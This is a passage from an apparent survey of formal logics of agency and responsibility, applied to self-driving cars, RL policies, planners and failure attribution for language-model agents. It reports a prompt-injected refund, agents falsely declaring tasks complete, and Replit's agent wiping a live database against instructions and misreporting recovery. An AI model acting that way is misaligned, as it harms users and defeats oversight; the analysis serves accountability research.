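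In the original logic, time never ends, so every model is infinite, and Isabelle's automatic tools could not handle infinite models. Meder therefore dropped the requirement that time never ends, but some of the logic's axioms could then no longer be proved. The tools often ran out of time with one of the two methods for deriving obligations, but they correctly proved or refuted every example with the other. Meder did not prove that the translation into Isabelle is faithful to the original logic in general, so these results support its faithfulness only for the examples tested.

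## Where have these logics been put to use?

In 2014 Sergot said he knew of very few applications of logics of agency, so it was unclear how useful they were in practice. A few tools existed by then, and researchers have built more since. Most of these tools check an agent's duties before it acts instead of attributing an outcome to it afterwards. None of the studies discussed here reports a deployment.

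### Rooms and hospital robots

Craven and Sergot's nC+, from 2008, is a language for describing how a system changes and which changes are acceptable. The designer writes laws such as "an agent that goes through the doorway is then in the next room", and a program turns them into a transition diagram of the kind Sergot's logic uses. The designer also writes laws that colour states and transitions green if they are acceptable and red if they are not. Each agent's part in a transition can be coloured the same way. In the main example, a few agents move between rooms under a rule about who may be alone with whom. The software can look for transitions in which the system reaches a red state although every agent kept its own rules, or in which an agent broke a rule because the others left it no way to comply. These checks need a record of what each agent did, which an ordinary transition diagram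 does not contain.

In 2005 Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello encoded Horty's logic of duty in Athena, a program for writing and checking proofs. They proposed that a robot should be able to prove that an action is permissible, and that an English translation of the proof could explain why the robot acted. A later version of the work used a prover to work out which codes of conduct would lead to the best outcome in an imagined case where two robots look after two hospital patients. Such a prover derives duties from other duties that its users already accept. It does not examine a robot's program, so it cannot show whether the robot will do what the proof requires.

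### A rule about right of way

The most developed application concerns self-driving cars. Intel's Mobileye division proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which should prevent all accidents if every car follows them. In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) translated some of the rules into Horty's logic to distinguish between saying that a car will change lanes, that it can, that it sees to it that it does, and that it ought to. The temporal logics that engineers normally use to check such systems have no operator for duty. Using their operator for "necessarily" instead would imply that every duty is fulfilled, because whatever is necessary is true.

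Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, improved the translation. One of the RSS rules is "Right-of-way is given, not taken." Let p mean that car i drives through a junction, and g that all the other cars have given it the right of way. Car i takes the right of way if p is true and g is false. We write ⊙[i]φ for "i ought to ensure φ", which in Horty's theory means that all of i's best available choices ensure φ. The first translation of the rule is then:

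⊙[i]¬(p ∧ ¬g)

This is equivalent to ⊙[i](¬p ∨ g), which means that the car ought to ensure that it stays out of the junction or has the right of way.

Suppose the road is wet and the car is sliding into the junction, so that p is settled. By the rule, each of the car's best choices guarantees ¬p ∨ g. Since ¬p is false on every history, each of these choices must guarantee g. We can therefore derive ⊙[i]g, which means that a car sliding out of control ought to make everyone else give way.

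Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reject this consequence as unreasonable, since the car has no control over the others. They replace the rule with one that they describe as more passive, by which the car ought to ensure that, at all times, if it does not have the right of way, it does not proceed:

⊙[i] always (¬g → ¬p)

However, ¬g → ¬p is equivalent to ¬p ∨ g, so the new rule has the same consequence for the sliding car. If we treat the rule as a fixed requirement, the absurd duty remains. If we instead derive duties from the values of histories, as Horty does, the car cannot have a duty that it is unable to fulfil, so the rule no longer applies once the car starts to slide.

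A better repair is available in their treatment of another rule, "Do not hit someone from behind." They consider requiring the car only to ensure that it does not *bring about* a collision. The same change to the right-of-way rule gives:

⊙[i]¬E_i(p ∧ ¬g)

The two kinds of rule compare as follows, assuming that the other cars decide freely whether to give way:

| Situation of car i | Ought to ensure that it does not take the right of way | Ought to ensure that it does not bring about taking it |
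|---|---|---|
| Can stop; the others have already refused to give way | must wait | must wait |
| Can stop; the others are deciding at the same moment | must wait | may drive on |
| Sliding and cannot stop | must make the others give way | nothing further required |

The repaired rule imposes no further requirement on the sliding car. But it is too lenient in the second row. A car that drives into the junction while the others are still deciding does not ensure that they refuse, so it does not bring about p ∧ ¬g. The repair therefore works only if the cars settle who has the right of way before any of them moves.

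The original wording also permits all the cars to wait forever. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a duty for the group as a whole to give someone the right of way. This duty forbids a standstill but does not determine which cars should yield. If no car yields, the group has failed in its duty, but we still have to work out which of its members are responsible.

### Causing other people's accidents

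Under RSS, a self-driving car has to avoid accidents between itself and others, but accidents between two other cars are not its concern. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object that a driver who keeps braking may cause the car behind to brake too, so that a third car runs into it. They read the RSS position as permission to refrain from refraining from such an accident. By a law of the deliberative stit, refraining from refraining is the same as doing:

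E_i ¬E_i ¬E_i φ ↔ E_i φ

They conclude that RSS allows cars to facilitate accidents between others.

The criticism of RSS is fair, but the formula does not fit the example. E_i φ requires that car i's choice guaranteed the accident, whereas repeated braking usually only makes one more likely, because the driver behind could still leave more room. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas avoid this problem by assuming an accident that the car can guarantee. To cover ordinary cases of facilitating an accident, we would need one of the weaker notions, such as Sergot's chance test or a comparison of probabilities.

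### Checking a highway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas derived these results by hand. They also wrote a program that checks whether a given system has a given duty, and tried it on a published controller for joining and leaving a highway. The model is small enough to draw in one diagram, and the weights on its transitions determine the value of each possible course of events. The program finds the best first actions, then uses an existing model checker, nuXmv, to test whether the required result holds in every course of events that starts with one of them.

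The program reported that the car has no duty to avoid collisions in any state from which a collision is still possible, because another car might hit it whatever it does. The car does not even have this duty on the condition that no collision ever happens. The condition affects how the program compares the car's choices, but the best choice must still guarantee safety by itself, and none does. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that avoiding collisions is a task for the cars as a group.

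In a second version of the model, the other car normally avoids collisions, and yielding has a high weight. When the first car is about to merge, it then does have a duty to avoid a collision in the next step. But when Shea-Blymyer and Abbas changed the weights to favour not yielding, the car lost that duty and gained permission to drive aggressively.

A designer might use this to test whether the weights reflect the intended priorities. It doesn't test whether the car behaves well by any outside standard, because the duties come from the same weights. In another check, a preference for careful cruising removed the car's permission to leave the highway early, which would be a problem for an ambulance.

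### Duties for trained policies

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the method to systems that learn from rewards. They compare choices by expected value, and an agent ought to ensure whatever following its best policy from then on would guarantee. In their example, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds. Each move goes in the intended direction 70 per cent of the time. The drone gets 10 points at the hospital and loses one point everywhere else, so the best policy takes the shortest route, which crosses a playground. The designers want it to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75.

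The program adjusts the policy in small steps. Each step raises the chance of avoiding the playground if that chance is below 0.75, and otherwise raises the expected reward. The chance settled around 0.75, with an expected reward of almost 120, compared with 142 for the policy that ignores the playground.

They also checked duties in a much larger model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and more than three million transitions. Each reported check of whether the cart had a particular duty took between 20 and 25 seconds. For each check, the program finds the policy with the highest expected reward, deletes every action that the policy does not use, and gives the remaining model to a standard probabilistic model checker.

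It is odd to call the drone's requirement a duty in this logic. By definition, the drone ought to ensure whatever its best policy ensures, and under that policy it almost always flies over the playground, so it has no duty to avoid the playground. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas in effect impose the requirement from outside and move the policy away from what is best under the logic.

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) distinguish two rewards, one for the agent's mission and another, which nobody writes down, for its norms. The agent's duty comes from the second reward. They admit that this may be circular, because constructing the second reward might first require a rule for which courses of events are best, and that rule would already determine the duty.

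Their algorithm starts with a policy that meets the requirement and improves it one state at a time, allowing only actions that leave a high enough chance of success from that state. They tested it on models with four and six states. On a task in the six-state model that involved avoiding a hazard, it found the best permitted policy in at most 42 of 100 runs, depending on how often it tried random actions.

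Makarova and Abbas claim that, without random actions, the algorithm always ends with a policy that meets the requirement, but checking each state separately does not guarantee this. Suppose a delivery robot must have at least a 0.5 chance of success. From the start, it reaches a corridor half the time and otherwise gets stuck. In the corridor, a slow route always succeeds, while a fast route earns more reward but succeeds only half the time. With the slow route, the robot's chance of success from the start is 0.5, which is just enough. The algorithm also allows the fast route, because the chance from the corridor is still 0.5, but the chance from the start then falls to 0.25, which is too low. To prevent this, the algorithm would have to recalculate the chance from the start before accepting each change.

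### Planning to avoid responsibility

*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) comes closer to attributing outcomes. It proposes a planner that lets an agent choose among plans by the responsibility it anticipates. De Giacomo and colleagues apply the same notion of anticipated responsibility to strategies. Passive responsibility has the looser meaning that the agent "could have prevented" the outcome.

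In one example, an autonomous vehicle approaches a junction and does not know whether a second vehicle has already crossed. Each can move or wait. If both move at once, they collide, and each is passively responsible for the collision. A vehicle that never moves is actively responsible for failing to cross.

Parker and colleagues prove that several agents with a shared, achievable goal will reach it, even if they cannot communicate, as long as each follows a plan that could not make it passively responsible for failure. For example, if two vehicles only need to avoid a collision, both can wait.

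But such plans may not exist. Suppose the goal is for both vehicles to cross within two steps without colliding. Whichever step one vehicle chooses for crossing, the other might choose the same one, and the first would then be passively responsible because it could have used the other step. If a vehicle does not plan to cross, it could be passively responsible for not crossing. Since every plan risks responsibility, the theorem does not help the vehicles. Like the cyclists, they need a convention about who goes first.

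Parker and colleagues outline how to use existing planning software to answer questions about responsibility. To test whether an agent is passively responsible for a failure, we keep the other agents' actions as they were and use the software to search for a plan that would have succeeded. If it finds one, the agent is passively responsible. They leave a full implementation to future work, so the method has not yet been tested on realistic planning problems.

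### Finding the faulty component without stit

Other researchers use game theory to attribute responsibility in verified systems. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives a definition of group responsibility that is close to passive responsibility. A group is responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the actual course of events, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome given what it knew, and if no smaller group meets this condition.

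Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025), in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, answer the same kind of question with a number. They start with a run of the system that broke a requirement. For each group of components, they ask whether the group could have met the requirement if it had chosen freely while the other components acted as they did on that run. When the run leaves a component's behaviour open, they assume either that it helps the group or that it works against the group. They then calculate each component's share of responsibility with the Shapley value, a power index that Mu and Najib also used for the vehicles in the snow.

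Their largest example is a model of a medical laboratory with 1,715,201 states. Ten centrifuges test samples for infection, and a model checker showed that the laboratory could report more clean samples than it had received. The model has 53 modules and shared actions to consider, which form about nine quadrillion groups, so the program starts with large blocks and splits only those that can make a difference. In less than 30 seconds, it found that the scheduler and Centrifuge 5 each had a responsibility of 1/2, and everything else had none. The code for Centrifuge 5 contained the wrong comparison sign, so the centrifuge could stop a test before three minutes had passed. The scheduler shared the responsibility because it could have avoided sending samples to that centrifuge.

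Engineers looking for a bug may need only these shares, but the shares can hide a distinction that stit makes. Two components each get 1/2 whether either could have prevented a failure alone or they could have prevented it only together. On the stricter reading, both are passively responsible if either could have prevented it alone, which is diffusion of responsibility, and neither is if they could have prevented it only together, which is a gap. To tell which it is in the laboratory, we need the explanation of what the scheduler could have done.

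With more components, the shares reflect some differences in what components can do alone or together. In an example from *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024), Alice can route a train to a certain place on her own, while Bob and Charlie can do so only together. If routing the train there was the only way to prevent a failure, the Shapley value gives Alice 2/3 of the responsibility and Bob and Charlie 1/6 each.

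### Which uses need the agency operators?

The drone and cart examples do not need these logics. Each model has only one agent and represents everything else as chance, so the calculation is ordinary probabilistic model checking. Makarova and Abbas note that their main theorem does not use the purely stit part of the logic. An engineer could drop the word "ought", state the required probability directly, and get the same policy.

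The highway check has to compare choices, but the program reduces "the car ensures φ" to "φ holds on every path that starts with this action", which an ordinary model checker can handle. Parker and colleagues' planner likewise uses stit to define the questions and planning software to answer them. In both cases the operators help people state what they want to know, but the software does not use them to find the answer.

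The operators are hardest to replace when a rule refers to what an agent does. Listing safe and unsafe states could not capture the difference between the two right-of-way rules, because a car can end up in the same place whether it drives or slides into the junction. The nC+ checks similarly have to distinguish an agent that broke a rule from one that other agents prevented from complying. These uses also have the smallest models, so these studies leave Sergot's question about practical usefulness open.

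## Can these logics be applied to AI agents built on language models?

Every verdict so far began with a model in which somebody had set out the agents' choices. Engineers had already built a model like this of the medical laboratory with the faulty centrifuge, to check the design, but nobody has such a model for an agent built on a language model.

A language model is a program that continues a text, one piece at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. At each step the model reads its instructions and everything that has happened so far, then writes a message or calls a tool, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. The loop then adds the result to the text that the model reads at the next step. Afterwards an investigator can read the log of these steps.

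A log records one history, but a stit verdict also depends on histories that did not happen. It supplies some parts of the model better than others:

| What a verdict needs | What the log supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's actual choice | The message or tool call at each step | Which other outputs would count as the same choice |
| Its other available choices | Often a list of the tools it could call | What it could have done with them |
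| The other agents' choices | Messages and calls that passed through the system | Choices made earlier or elsewhere, such as the agent's permissions |
| What stayed open | Nothing | Other results that the same choices could have had |
| The outcome | Tool results and the agent's own report | An independent check |

An agent's own report is poor evidence of whether it completed its task. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, study "silent failures", in which an agent stops before finishing the task, encounters no error and replies as fluently as if it had succeeded. They therefore judge success by the final state of the database and ignore the conversation.

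The available choices are a harder problem. A language model gives almost any text some small probability, so we could treat every possible wording as a separate choice. But then an apology that began "Dear" and one that began "Hello" would be different acts, and the verdict might depend on the difference. It is more sensible to take the tool calls and their important details as the choices, such as whom the agent refunds and how much. (As with other policies that act partly at random, this counts the random draw as the agent's and not as nature's.)

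### Replaying a run from a chosen step

We can estimate the missing histories by running the agent again. We restore the situation just before some step, replace the agent's action with a different one, and let the same agent continue by itself. The model's output is partly random, so we repeat this several times, and each run gives us one history from the alternative choice. We can also rerun the agent with its original action to get more histories from the choice it actually made.

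Replay is better at refuting some claims than at proving them. A single success after the original action shows that the action did not ensure the failure, and one after a different action shows that the failure was avoidable. But an action ensures failure only if *every* history in the choice fails, which no number of repetitions can establish. If five runs out of five fail, the chance of success could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Even after 300 failures in a row, it could still be about 1 per cent.

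In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used this method on agents in the simulated back office of an online shop. In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the refunds, emailed the customer at step 43 and declared the task complete at step 44. The run failed because the required email was missing or incomplete. Canale and Soulis asked 13 language models to read the log, pick a step and propose one replacement action. They ran each proposal five times and, as a control, ran the agent's original action five times from the same step.

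| Step | Replacement action | Successes with the replacement | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 or 1 of 5, depending on the order | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 or 4 of 5, depending on the email | 1 of 5 |

The original email did not ensure the failure, because one of the runs that kept it succeeded. But most of the proposed emails led to success in all five runs, so the agent could have prevented the failure, at least on the looser reading. The stricter reading requires a guarantee, and five successes are evidence of one but not proof.

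The original action at step 34 did not ensure the failure either. Three of the runs from step 42 succeeded, and they belong to the same choice at step 34 because they also contain the original action there. All five runs from step 34 that kept the original action failed, so a small sample can make an outcome look ensured when it is not.

The agent became actively responsible only at step 44, when it declared the task complete while the email was still wrong. This ended the run and guaranteed the failure. Until then, failure was not certain, since one run with the original email had still succeeded. None of the 13 models picked step 44, and an engineer would have little use for it, because knowing that the agent stopped too soon does not help much in finding out what it had got wrong.

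The control runs matter because agents often recover by themselves. When Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7 per cent of the runs succeeded. A success after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the correction helped, unless we compare the success rate with that of such a control. Over 62 failed runs, corrections by the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate 51.3 percentage points above the control. The differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably, and five of the failures could not be repaired by any model.

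An investigator who finds a successful correction still has to ask whether the agent could have known about it. Gladyshev and colleagues compare this to a safe whose password exists but is no use to someone who doesn't know it. The 13 models had read the whole run and knew that it had failed. Canale and Soulis also had some models watch the runs as they unfolded, with one chance to replace an irreversible action. Corrections by one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, raised the success rate by 45.2 points in hindsight but only 30.6 points live. Three other models showed no significant difference, so hindsight does not always make prevention look easier than it was.

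### Chance and a changing environment

A replay may turn out differently even if nothing is changed. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that models on shared servers can vary their output even at "temperature 0", the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. The causes include rounding errors and the number of requests the server processes together. Shah therefore compares how often each outcome occurs across many replays.

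When we repeat an early step, the agent also makes all its later choices again. An irrelevant early step can then seem important, because repeating it gives the agent another chance at the step that mattered. Shah therefore looks for the *latest* step at which choosing again still clearly changes the outcome, and calls it the point of commitment.

In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The support agent reads it, decides to comply, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. Shah blames the decision and regards the call as its mechanical consequence. The same answer follows in stit if the decision made the call inevitable, because the refund was then settled before the call. If the agent could still have stopped after deciding, it brought about the refund only by making the call. We can find out which is true by repeating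 the run from just before the call.

Restoring the environment is also harder than it looks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved copies of 24 situations in a test environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They then continued from each copy with a fixed rule for acting, to rule out variation from a language model. Runs from copies of the same situation always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. They differed because the copies had left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers. Restoring that position too removed all the differences. None of the differences had affected the final result, so checking only the results would have missed the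 problem.

We should reuse the same random numbers if we want to know whether this particular run would have gone better had the agent acted differently. Reusing them amounts to treating nature as an agent and holding its choice fixed. If we want to know how likely the agent's action was to lead to failure, we should use new random numbers, which leaves nature's choice open. When a model runs on another company's servers, using new numbers may be our only option.

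Some effects also cannot be undone. An investigator cannot take back a refund that a customer has spent, or make a user forget a message. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools and leave out real tools with lasting effects. Replay therefore works best when the whole system is software and somebody kept a copy of its data.

### Naming the agent and the step at fault

Most work on automated failure attribution avoids these difficulties by not replaying anything. A language model, or a smaller program trained for the purpose, reads the log and names the agent and the step at fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined the task and introduced a benchmark for it called Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people marked the agent responsible and the step where it made the "decisive error". At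 the time, the best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5 per cent of cases, while the best for identifying the step was right in only 14.2 per cent.

Results have since improved a great deal. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first have a model identify which steps used information from which earlier ones, and then trace the failure back through these links. Their accuracy was 72.3 per cent for the agent and 52.7 per cent for the step. Newer models also do much better without special methods. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several models from 2026, and the best accuracy for the step was 52 per cent on the benchmark's shorter logs and 39 per cent on its longer ones.

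Scores are much higher on *Who&When Pro* (2026), a benchmark of 12,326 failures, each made by replaying a successful run up to some step and injecting an error there. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in 91.4 per cent of the benchmark's text-based test cases, using a model's internal activity as well as the log. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 90.9 per cent by comparing the wording of the steps. But it found the right step in only 27.1 per cent of the 218 failures in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which arose naturally.

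Part of the gap comes from clues that the injection leaves in the logs. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines an agent in *Who&When Pro* that normally records its reasoning. Its log contains no reasoning after the injected error, so picking the last step with recorded reasoning finds the faulty step 99.7 per cent of the time. Models trained on these cases scored almost 100 per cent, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps.

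A program can also score well on natural failures by following a simple rule. In the benchmark data that Naagarajan and Streif examined, always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time, but it did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay. An investigator who relies on one of these programs should therefore check which kind of failure it was tested on, and treat its answer as a suggestion of where to start replaying.

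Even a perfect score would not amount to a stit verdict, because a decisive error is not the same as active or passive responsibility. A decisive error is the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This is closest to passive responsibility on the looser reading, because the other agents may act differently after the correction but their way of responding stays the same, as in De Giacomo and colleagues' definition. It is not active responsibility, because a decisive error need not have guaranteed the failure. For example, the incomplete email was a mistake worth correcting, but the agent could still have recovered from it.

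The decisive error is narrower than passive responsibility in two ways. First, it has to be a mistake, whereas an agent can be passively responsible for failing to do something it had no reason to do. Second, if correcting any one of several mistakes could have saved the task, only the earliest counts. Suppose a search agent misreads a figure and a checking agent overlooks the error. Correcting either mistake might have saved the task, so both agents are passively responsible, but only the search agent's mistake is the decisive error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failure can have several reasonable attributions, and proposes naming all of them with the reasons for each.

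There may also be no decisive error. Suppose two agents independently make mistakes, each of which is enough to ruin a task. Correcting only one mistake would not save the task, so a search for a decisive error would identify neither agent. Yet both are actively responsible, like the two companies that each released enough waste to kill the fish.

Naagarajan and Streif draw a distinction closer to the one between active and passive responsibility. They call a failure a "harmful action" if some step put the goal out of reach, and an "omission" if the agent stopped while it could still have reached the goal. Of 596 failures by customer-service agents, only 66 were harmful actions that replay could confirm. In the other cases, the agent did not bring it about that the goal was out of reach, because the goal was still reachable when the agent stopped. But if the outcome in question is that the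 task was unfinished when the run ended, the agent did bring that about by stopping, as the agent in the online shop did at step 44.

### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and more than a thousand companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did. Lemkin described all this in public posts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

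We need a model with at least three choices to reach a verdict. Replit let the agent's commands reach live data, when it could have kept them apart. Lemkin went on using the agent with live data, when he could have stopped. The agent ran the command, when it could have waited for permission. We assume that the command was certain to wipe the database and that nothing else could have done so.

| Criterion | Agent | Lemkin | Replit |
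|---|---|---|---|
| Brought about the deletion when it chose | yes | no | no |
| Active responsibility by Shi's definition, starting from Replit's choice | no | no | no |
| Passive responsibility, on either reading | yes | yes | yes |
| Sergot's chance test, applied when each one chose | yes | yes | yes |
| Deletion was an expected result of the choice | yes | no | no |
| Made the decisive error | yes | not considered | not considered |

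The agent alone brought about the deletion, because its command guaranteed it. The agent could still have left the data alone after Replit and Lemkin had made their choices. But all three could have prevented the deletion, and both Replit and Lemkin made it possible.

In the second row, Shi's definition leaves a responsibility gap. Under this definition, an agent is actively responsible only if it could have guaranteed the outcome from the start. This agent could not, because Replit could have kept it away from the live data, so nobody is actively responsible. If the model starts at the agent's own choice instead, the agent is actively responsible and the gap disappears. Anyone who uses Shi's definition therefore has to justify where the model begins.

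The last row reflects the benchmarks' task, which is to choose among the agents' steps. A program that reads the log can therefore name the command but never Replit's decision about the databases, which is what Replit changed. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) partly fills this gap with a program that decides whether a failure in a coding test was the agent's fault or was caused by a defect in the task. The best version, which could run the code itself, agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another.

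Lemkin's instruction does not change his column in the table, because telling the agent to stop did not guarantee that it would. The instruction matters more for judging what the agent knew, since it was in the text the agent had received. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but this is more text from the model, produced after the event, and is not good evidence of what the agent intended when it ran the command.

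To help check the assumptions, Replit could restore the project with a copy of the data and rerun the agent a hundred times from the step before the command, both with and without Lemkin's instruction. We would judge Replit's decision to give the agent access differently if it wiped the data in one run out of a hundred than if it did so in fifty. But even if the agent ran the command every time, it would be a mistake to assume that it had to. Under that assumption, the agent would have had only one option, and Lemkin, who made the last choice before the agent acted, would count as having brought about the deletion.

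### Legal liability

Only the agent brought about the deletion, but it is the one party of the three that can't be sued. Courts hold people and companies liable, so they need a way to connect what the agent did to someone who can pay.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, closes off one way of avoiding this. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If somebody sued Replit there, Replit could not defend itself by showing that the agent, and not the company, brought about the deletion. The person suing would still have to prove the rest of the case, for instance that Replit had been careless. Replit could still dispute that its conduct caused the harm or that the harm was foreseeable, and could point to the fault of others, including a user who left live data within the agent's reach.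 Most of these arguments concern what each party could have prevented or expected, so the columns for Replit and Lemkin in the table remain relevant.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The defect does not have to make the damage certain. Suppose a defect makes a delivery robot brake too late one time in a thousand, and it hits someone. The manufacturer did not bring about the injury by selling the robot, since the robot might never have hit anybody, but it can still be liable. Its liability to the injured person does not shrink if somebody else, such as a careless cyclist, also contributed to the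 accident.

Under the directive, a court can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs, and must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to do so. It must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely. Doubt can therefore count against the manufacturer, much as doubt about the environment counted against the agent when De Giacomo and colleagues attributed responsibility from a record. In the logic, by contrast, a single unlikely exception makes "ensures" false.

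Lemkin could not have used the directive even if it had applied to his case. It covers the destruction of data only if nobody uses the data for professional purposes, and his database was a list of business contacts.
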